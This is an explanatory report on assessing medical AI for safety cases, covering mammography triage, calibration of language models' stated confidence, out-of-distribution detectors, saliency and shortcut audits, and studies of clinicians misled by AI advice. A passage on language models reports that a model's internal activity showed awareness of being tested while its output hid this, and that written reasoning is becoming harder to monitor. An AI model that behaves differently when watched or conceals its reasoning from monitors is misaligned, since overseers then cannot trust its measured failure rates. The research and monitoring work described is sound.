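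*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) measured this trade-off on past German mammograms. Software cleared exams with very low scores, flagged those with very high scores, and left the rest to a radiologist. The test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that had supplied no training data. The last four rows below differ only in how low a score had to be for the software to clear an exam.

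| Who decides | Exams correctly cleared by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, least cautious setting | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Both | 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| Both | 53.1% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| Both, most cautious setting | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |

The software alone was worse than a radiologist, but the two together could be better than either. The real gains are probably somewhat smaller. The test included only cancers that screening had found, so it could not count those that both radiologists had missed. The study was also a simulation in which radiologists accepted every confident verdict, and the software's maker funded the study.

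*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study that included cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The researchers used half of 41,469 past exams to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The software produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. It decided 38% of exams alone, and two radiologists read the rest. Together they would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 if two radiologists had read every exam, and recalled almost the same number of women.

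On the exams it decided alone, the software had a sensitivity of 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The published rates imply only about 77 cancers among these exams, so the 95% interval for the software's sensitivity is roughly 76% to 92%. This is encouraging evidence for a trial, but it is too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss of sensitivity in a safety case. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the software would save radiologists less time in a clinic with many such patients.

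### The stated confidence of language models

A language model can give a confidence score in words when a user asks how sure it is of an answer. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. Newer models have since replaced those they tested.

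| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. The average error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of each figure is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer the same score would show an average error of about 0.024 on 100 questions at 90% accuracy. The difference between specialties is still large enough that a hospital should not rely on one overall figure.

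A referral rule needs low stated confidence to identify the wrong answers, and these results do not establish that it does. In a test on medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) measured confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking how well its answers agreed. One model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had an average confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so no confidence threshold would have helped decide which cases to refer.

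Missing information is a more realistic difficulty, since patients often leave out something important. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that five language models often remained highly confident when the case description lacked information needed to answer. Proprietary models abstained more often than open ones, but still made confident errors. A good calibration score on complete exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will be well calibrated when it takes a patient's history.

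Developers with access to a model's internal probabilities can often get more accurate confidence scores from them than by asking the model how confident it is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated confidence with the probability they had assigned to their chosen answer. On 2,487 questions, the internal probability gave a better (lower) Brier score for every model, though GPT-4o's score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09.

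Simple corrections also help with calibration. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found ECEs of 0.24 to 0.49 in two small open models. Rescaling the probabilities with a single number removed 82% to 93% of this error, but the models were still not accurate enough to be useful. To reach 90% coverage, conformal sets had to include between 63% and 89% of the possible answers. When the better model answered only the fifth of English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%, which would still be far too high for most medical uses.

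More recent models can do much better, but the same threshold can give very different results from one model to another. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that assign a probability to each possible answer. The table shows the results when three of them kept only answers with a probability of at least 0.90.

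| Model | Answers kept | Error rate on answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 69% | 1.7% |
| Luna Decisions | 77% | 2.7% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 59% | 12.8% |

Solar Decide Flash kept the fewest answers and still had the highest error rate. A hospital that changes its model therefore has to choose and test a new threshold, even if both models report probabilities on the same scale.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

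Confidence scores are least reliable for inputs unlike those in the training data. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays can enter a retinal screening system by mistake. Software that can output only "disease" or "no disease" has to divide its score between the two, so it might label a chest X-ray "no disease" with a confidence of 0.99. Developers therefore add a detector that measures how much an input differs from the training data and rejects the input if the difference exceeds a cut-off.

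The conformal method can set this cut-off. If the developer runs the detector on 999 ordinary photographs and uses the 950th smallest result as the cut-off, the detector will reject at most 5% of ordinary photographs on average. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned its results at random would also meet the guarantee, but would let through 95% of chest X-rays.

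Detectors therefore need tests on unfamiliar images as well, and the results are often poor. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, sets each detector to correctly identify 95% of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images, then measures its error rate on the other group. Error rates varied widely and were often above 50%.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 images sent to the retinal software are of the wrong kind, and its detector catches half of them while rejecting 5% of ordinary photographs. Staff would have to look at about 5,000 ordinary photographs to find 50 images of the wrong kind, and the software would still give a verdict on the other 50. The developer should measure both error rates separately for each kind of unfamiliar image clinics are likely to send, such as external photographs or pictures from an unapproved camera. Catching 299 out of 299 external photographs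 supports a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of them, but not a claim about kinds of image that nobody tested.

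## What explanation methods add to the evidence

Suppose a hospital photographed patients with suspected eye disease on one camera and everyone else on another, and the first camera leaves a dark notch at the edge of each picture. Software trained on these photographs could learn to detect the notch instead of the disease. It would score well on test photographs from the same hospital, and a result of 57 detections in 60 patients would not show whether it had learned to recognise the notch or haemorrhages. Researchers call this kind of learned rule a shortcut. Developers look for shortcuts using explanation methods, which show people what a model's outputs depend on.

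### The main kinds of method

The simplest approach is to use a model that people can understand directly. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. A doctor can see from the weights how much heavy sedation raises a patient's predicted need for a ventilator. Jia and colleagues caution that even these models become hard to interpret when they have very many inputs or inputs of very different kinds.

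Other methods analyse a model after training. Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to one output. A common version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a prize among players. Suppose a model gives the average patient a 40% chance of needing a ventilator for longer. Knowing only that a patient is sedated raises this to 70%, knowing only that the patient has a high oxygen setting raises it to 50%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. Sedation adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 35. Oxygen adds 10 or 20, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 50 points, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average patient's. With 25 inputs there are about 34 million combinations, so SHAP usually approximates the scores.

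For images, attribution usually produces a saliency map, a heat map of the areas that most influenced the output. On a photograph of a diseased retina, the map should highlight the haemorrhage and not the notch.

A counterfactual is a slightly altered case that gets a different output. If a model recommends keeping a patient on a ventilator, a counterfactual might be the same patient with a successful breathing trial. Developers can also look for influential training cases, the examples that most affected a particular output. If the retinal software misses disease in an eye, these might be similar photographs that a specialist mislabelled as healthy.

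Concept-based methods, such as TCAV, estimate how much a human-defined concept influences a prediction. Clinicians could define "small haemorrhage" with a set of example photographs and measure how strongly it raises the software's disease score. Jia and colleagues find this approach appealing for images because a highlighted region may not mean anything to a doctor. For instance, a bright patch over the optic nerve does not show whether the software responded to the nerve's colour, shape or size.

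### What an explanation changes in the numbers

An explanation can expose a defect that the test results don't show, and it can reduce doubt about whether the result will hold at another clinic. It does not change the number of failures counted in the test, so the retinal software's measured sensitivity is still 95%, however sensible its heat maps look.

The size of that reduction depends on how good the method is at finding shortcuts. Suppose an assessor sees a 30% chance that the retinal software relies on a shortcut. An audit with an explanation method finds 60% of shortcuts, and raises a false alarm for 10% of models that have none. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a shortcut is

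(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%.

| Share of shortcuts the audit finds | False alarms | Chance of a shortcut after a clean audit | Chance of a shortcut after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| 60% | 10% | 16% | 72% |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, the audit raises an alarm equally often whether or not the model uses a shortcut, so its result provides no information about which is the case, however persuasive the heat maps are. Repeating an audit with the same method also adds little, because it will probably miss the same shortcuts.

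The assessor can use the 16% to estimate performance. Suppose the software would miss 30% of diseased patients at a new clinic if it relies on a shortcut and 5% if it does not. The expected miss rate is 12.5% before the audit and 9% after a clean audit. A small test at the new clinic would be more informative. If the software examined ten diseased patients there without missing any, the chance of a shortcut would fall from 30% to about 2%. The audit is more useful when the developer has no patients from the new clinic yet, or when the shortcut might work there too.

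### The ventilator study

Jia and colleagues based part of a safety argument on explanation methods for a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia.

The team compared six kinds of model on the same hospital records. A convolutional neural network had the highest area under the ROC curve, at 0.923, followed by logistic regression at 0.827. The network is much harder to interpret, but the team judged that its better performance justified using it and recorded this trade-off in the argument. The published margins of error are ±0.010 for the network and ±0.000 for logistic regression. A margin of zero can't account for chance in which patients were selected, so the margins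 probably show only how much the results varied when the team repeated the training.

Three explanation methods then supported three different claims.

| Claim | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The predictions depend on clinically sensible factors | Feature attribution (DeepLIFT), averaged over all patients | Sedation, oxygen level, ventilator mode and two airway pressures ranked highest; ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero |
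| Small changes in the inputs do not flip the prediction | Counterfactuals (DiCE) | For one patient, each altered case that flipped the prediction changed at least 5 of the 25 inputs |
| The team chose suitable training data | Influential training cases | For one patient, 3 of the 15 most harmful training cases were people whose tube had to go back in |

The claim about sensible factors, which the paper calls clinical association, has the broadest support. The ranking agreed with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators and with the opinion of clinicians. But an average can hide a factor that matters a lot for a few patients. The high rank of ventilator mode could also be a warning. Clinicians set the mode, and they may change it because they have already begun to take the patient off the ventilator. The model's predictions would then partly reflect that decision, as the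 first Epic sepsis model's did when it used antibiotic orders. The attribution method can show that the model relies on ventilator mode, but someone with clinical knowledge has to decide whether it should.

The evidence for robustness is much weaker. It comes from one patient, a 78-year-old woman whom the model would have kept on the ventilator, with a score of 0.93. In all three counterfactuals, she had completed a breathing trial, her ventilator was in a different mode, and one of its pressure settings was lower. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough and mark the claim as incomplete. Also, finding a change to five inputs that flips the prediction does not prove that no change to four would. A robustness claim needs that proof, or at least a thorough search.

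The team had to decide whether to train on patients who needed the tube again within 48 hours, since doctors might have removed it too early. It trained one network with these patients and one without, and their accuracy differed only slightly. It then examined a test patient on whom the networks disagreed, and estimated how the error on that patient would change if each training case counted slightly more. Among the influential failed removals, more worsened the prediction than improved it, so the team left such patients out. That was sensible on clinical grounds, but the team had picked a test patient for whom the network trained without failed removals was right and the other was wrong. Test patients for whom the reverse was true might have given the opposite impression.

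Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable because they let clinicians apply their judgement to a model they could not otherwise inspect. But they consider explanations insufficient to assure safety, partly because researchers have no agreed way to measure an explanation's quality. An explanation of a complex model also has to leave something out, since a completely faithful one could replace the model. And it describes what the model does without showing that the model's behaviour is correct. Jia and colleagues would still expect clinical trials before anyone used the model on patients, and would regenerate the explanations after every update.

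The argument also lacks a numerical limit on how often the model may be too early or too late, which no explanation could supply. Its safety requirement is only that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

If a safety case relies on explanations, it needs evidence about the explanations themselves. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for this. Its top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and the developer has to support it with three others:

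- **Right method.** The method explains what people need to know, and does so faithfully. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes.
- **Right context.** The explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place. A doctor may need one beside every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to produce one only after an incident.
- **Right format.** Those people can understand it.

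Different audiences need different explanations. Developers mostly want to know how a model behaves overall, so they can predict and correct its failures. Doctors want to know about the patient in front of them, and accident investigators want to know about the decision that caused harm.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to the Moorfields retinal system, in which one network maps the tissues and a second uses the map to suggest a referral. Clinicians work in the same order. Because the map is the second network's actual input, it is faithful in a way that a heat map may not be. A clinician who sees that the map is missing a pocket of fluid therefore has good reason to doubt the referral. But neither network's workings are explained, so if the map were correct and the referral wrong, the error would be unexplained.

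The claim about format has weaker support. Ward and Habli infer that clinicians will understand the map because it is already part of their normal process, but Picardi and Habli's assurance case for the same system left open the claim that the map is useful to clinicians. A developer could support that claim by giving clinicians some faulty maps and counting how many they notice.

Faithfulness is also hard to establish. A developer can approximate a complex model with a simple rule and check how often the two agree. Ward and Habli warn that even a rule with very high agreement can mislead, because it may not capture what causes the output and because different rules can agree with the model equally well. Suppose the hospital used the camera with the notch mostly for older patients. A rule based on age might then closely match the software's outputs, and people would attribute those outputs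 to age even though the software was detecting the notch.

### Testing whether saliency maps are faithful

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. Second, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of one trained on the original labels. If a network trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same maps, those maps cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

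Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Plain gradients measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and Grad-CAM does something similar with the features in a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Other researchers had already used Guided BackProp in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images.

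Some results depended on how people looked at the maps. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several of the model's layers had been randomized. The map's values had changed a lot, including whether each pixel counted for or against the model's prediction, but someone glancing at it could easily have missed this.

Later work has made the failures less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer, so a good map had to highlight that object. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp passed this version. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT, the method in the ventilator study, also responded as it should to random parameters. Researchers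 still use the original procedure. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it to check the maps of a new kind of network. Passing it is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

A medical developer could adapt the two-object test to measure an audit's detection rate. The developer could add an artificial notch to the diseased photographs in a training set, train several models on that set, and ask auditors who do not know about the notch to examine the models' maps. Auditing models trained without the notch would give the false-alarm rate. These rates would apply only to shortcuts that resemble the notch, but they would be better supported than the 60% and 10% assumed above.

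Another approach is to compare saliency maps with experts' markings. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to show how closely humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the first outlines was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's. Its overlap was higher than the second group's on two findings and 76% lower on lung lesions. It did worst on abnormalities that were small, numerous or complex in shape, so it may also do poorly on small haemorrhages in the retina.

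The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the curve of 0.969, yet the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the map was wrong, or the model was relying on something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell which, but a safety case would need to establish this. Agreement with radiologists is therefore not a measure of faithfulness. A faithful map of software that detects the notch would score badly on agreement, while a method that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray might score quite well.

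Tests based on the model's own response can also disagree with human judgement. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the most highlighted parts of chest X-rays and measured how well they preserved the model's prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for randomly chosen parts, although its maps had looked more focused to the researchers than those of higher-scoring methods. The researchers advise caution about the measure. A developer who can choose among such measures after seeing the results can make almost any method look good, so the safety case should specify the measure in advance, as it would a performance goal.

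Some developers instead build the explanation into the model. *MedicalPatchNet*, published in 2026, describes a chest X-ray model that works on separate patches of the image. The paper compares the model's maps with Grad-CAM's, using the outlines that Saporta and colleagues released.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 software

The best evidence that explanations can expose a serious defect comes from software for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, many teams combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore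 help a model predict the disease.

The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues investigated the reason in three steps:

1. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, arrows that someone had drawn on it, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.
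2. The team trained other networks to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also frequently added or removed the letters.
3. The team swapped the letters between positive and negative images. A letter in the style of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

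The third step, changing the marker and measuring the output, is the most important for a safety case because it tests whether the model relies on the marker. A heat map only suggests that it does. The test also doesn't depend on whether the saliency method is faithful.

The drop in performance on Spanish images had already shown that something was wrong. The explanations identified the cause. They also cast doubt on the remaining performance, because the models relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in both collections. An outside test can't detect a shortcut that also works at the outside hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. They also concluded that explanations should be required before clinical use, which others dispute.

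In the same episode, an audit missed a model's reliance on shortcuts. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, presented a model whose images of healthy lungs all came from one collection and whose COVID-19 images came from four others. They audited it with an explanation method and found that it relied on relevant parts of the image. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, the final version of DeGrave's study found that several models that other teams had proposed relied on shortcuts. Imaging Technology News names COVID-Net as one of them and reports evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed it, though perhaps only for research. A safety case that cited the original audit would have been wrong about whether the model relied on shortcuts, which the audit was meant to detect.

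*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* later used Grad-CAM to find a similar shortcut in another COVID-19 model, which relied heavily on the letter R in the corner of the X-ray. This may have been because hospitals often laid COVID-19 patients face down, which made it more practical to place the letter on the detector. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, from August 2026, still describes shortcuts as a major concern. It points to newer methods that try to change what a model learns, for instance by training it on records of where radiologists look. A developer who uses one of these methods still has to test whether the shortcut is gone, and swapping the marker again would be a good way to do it.

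### The internal activity and written reasoning of language models

General-purpose language models are too large for anyone to inspect in full, and a heat map cannot summarise a conversation. For several years, interpretability researchers hoped to explain such networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Two leading teams have now changed their priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months.

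One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes the activity, which is a list of numbers, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information. But the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could be good enough to recover the numbers and still include false statements. The team therefore checked its main findings with independent methods.

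Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool turned up cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, but its written output did not mention this. A failure rate measured in such tests may therefore be too low. The tool gives an assessor a specific reason to doubt the rate, though it does not correct it.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its models in use, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A safety case can still include a secondary monitor in its calculations, because the monitor's detection rate can be measured whether or not its descriptions are faithful. If a monitor catches 70 of 100 known dangerous answers, the 95% interval for its detection rate starts at about 60%. A detection rate of 60% would reduce a dangerous-answer rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500. It is hard to find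 100 examples that resemble the failures the model will produce in use, so researchers often have to create them by training a model to misbehave.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help people catch problems, but the model may reach its answer in ways the text leaves out. Lindsey reports that this is a growing concern. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence that written reasoning was informative in one model therefore does not carry over to its successor.

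A developer can test a medical chatbot's written reasoning the way DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters on X-rays. Suppose the chatbot recommends a low dose of a drug and gives the patient's poor kidney function as the reason. The developer can change only the kidney result to normal and see whether the dose changes. If the dose stays the same in 30 of 100 such cases where it should have changed, the stated reason did not determine the dose in those 30 cases and would have misled a doctor who relied on it to check the recommendation.

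## Whether strong performance evidence can do without explanations

Suppose the retinal software missed almost nobody in tests on thousands of diseased patients at outside clinics, but no one could explain how it reached its results. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) calls a model a black box if its calculations are too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps them secret. Whether a hospital should use such a model depends partly on whether a model people can understand would perform as well and whether clinicians catch more errors when they see explanations, both of which researchers can test. It also depends on whether a hospital owes patients reasons even when the reasons make nobody safer.

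### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much of the breast as they could, based on a theory of how cancer recurs that clinical trials later showed was wrong. London therefore wants developers to test each use of a system thoroughly, and regulators to restrict the system to the uses that passed. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" because it would lead to more deaths.

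The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a model's error rate can change when a clinic buys a new camera, while aspirin is the same substance in every hospital. London does ask for tests on several data sets and for audits after release, which would deal with much of this problem.

A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case for London. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used these rankings to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld it from patients who depended on it. London replies that the model was right about the risk of death under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. But someone has to notice that the questions differ, and a test against the hospital's records would not have revealed the danger,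 because patients with asthma did die less often in those records.

### Validation in place of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that explanation methods can fail in ways that mislead a doctor deciding about one patient. Until suitable explanation methods exist, they want developers to validate models rigorously on data from both inside and outside the original source. They caution against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

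The COVID-19 software described in the previous section is a good counterexample to relying on validation alone, because explanation methods pointed to a shortcut that the outside test could not have exposed. This is a strong reason for developers to use explanation methods when auditing a model, but a much weaker reason to show doctors a heat map beside every diagnosis. A developer could therefore accept both arguments.

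### Whether readable models cost accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) also distrusts explanations that developers add afterwards, but proposes instead using models that people can understand from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* agrees, arguing that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model and that a black box may never be necessary for a high-stakes decision. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, Rudin holds that a readable model could in principle replace any black box, while London counters that readable models often take far longer to train.

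The neural network in the York ventilator study clearly outperformed logistic regression, but this does not refute Rudin. Logistic regression is one of the simplest readable models, and Rudin's claim is about the best one that somebody could build with enough effort. The claim is hard to refute because its defenders can always blame a failure on too little effort. A developer can still run a useful test by building the best readable model the budget allows and comparing it with the black box on the same patients.

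If the readable model is less accurate, another part of the system has to make up the difference. Suppose that among the 1,000 diseased patients in a population of 100,000, a readable version of the retinal software misses 30 (3%) and the black box misses 10 (1%). The health service in the worked example tolerates one serious missed case, so the human grader may overlook only 1 of the readable version's 30 misses, compared with 1 of the black box's 10. The readable version is therefore as safe only if being able to read it helps the grader cut the share of the software's misses they overlook from 10% to about 3%. Experiments on users can show whether such an improvement is realistic.

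### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that an explanation method is itself an algorithm. A doctor who trusts a model because of a heat map therefore needs a reason to trust the heat map. They would base trust on evidence that the process as a whole is reliable, including tests against known results, checks of whether the results survive changes to the model, the record of past use, and expert judgement. They accept that insight into a model's workings can add to this evidence, but not that such insight is sufficient on its own.

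They also distinguish trusting a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable model warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis. Two doctors both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics immediately and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The model's reliability does not determine which doctor is right.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". Durán and Jongsma's theory explains why performance evidence can justify trust, but its main weakness for a safety case is that it sets no numerical threshold for that evidence. It requires only that a reliable process give trustworthy results "most of the time", and *From understanding to justifying*, a later statement of the theory for forensic evidence, tolerates occasional errors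 and even low predictive accuracy. In the worked example, retinal software that detects 95% of cases is right most of the time but misses five times as many serious cases as the health service allows.

### Clinicians who saw biased advice

In a randomised study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and laboratory results of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They first judged two cases without a model, to measure their normal accuracy, and then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers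 had made systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%. The table adds the published changes to that figure.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This could easily be chance, or it could be a useful effect that the study was too small to confirm, since a gain of 7.2 points would undo nearly two-thirds of the harm. A safety case should not rely on that possibility. Most of the harm remained even though the explanations showed on screen what was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they explicitly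 showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Based on the same figures, a hospital could expect predictions without explanations to do more good than harm only if fewer than about one in five were biased. With explanations, the limit is about one in three. Both limits are very uncertain.

Saliency maps added little in another experiment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

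Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, but they make it harder to believe that a grader who sees the retinal software's result will catch nine in ten of its misses.

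### Advice from language models

A language model can write out reasons that a doctor can check against medical knowledge, so its explanations might work better than heat maps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

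Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify errors. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%), which could account for several of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step group still did better in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this also removed many of the cases where it could have helped.

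Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when they saw the step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a single diagnosis with a short explanation, they followed a wrong one in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. So the reasoning does not seem to have made them better at rejecting errors. They did worse with a list of five diagnoses, following a wrong first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Doctors are used to lists of possible diagnoses, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may seem complete and discourage them from considering others.

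Citations are another way to let doctors check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical sources and cites them. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and judging whether its citations supported it. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

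In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Decisions | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

It was reasonable for the doctors to give the citations some weight. When most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But relying on citations also meant that the doctors could be misled when one appeared to support a wrong answer. The study had no group that saw answers without citations, so it cannot show how many right answers the doctors would have abandoned without them. Questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may also be harder.

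Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult AI advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice.

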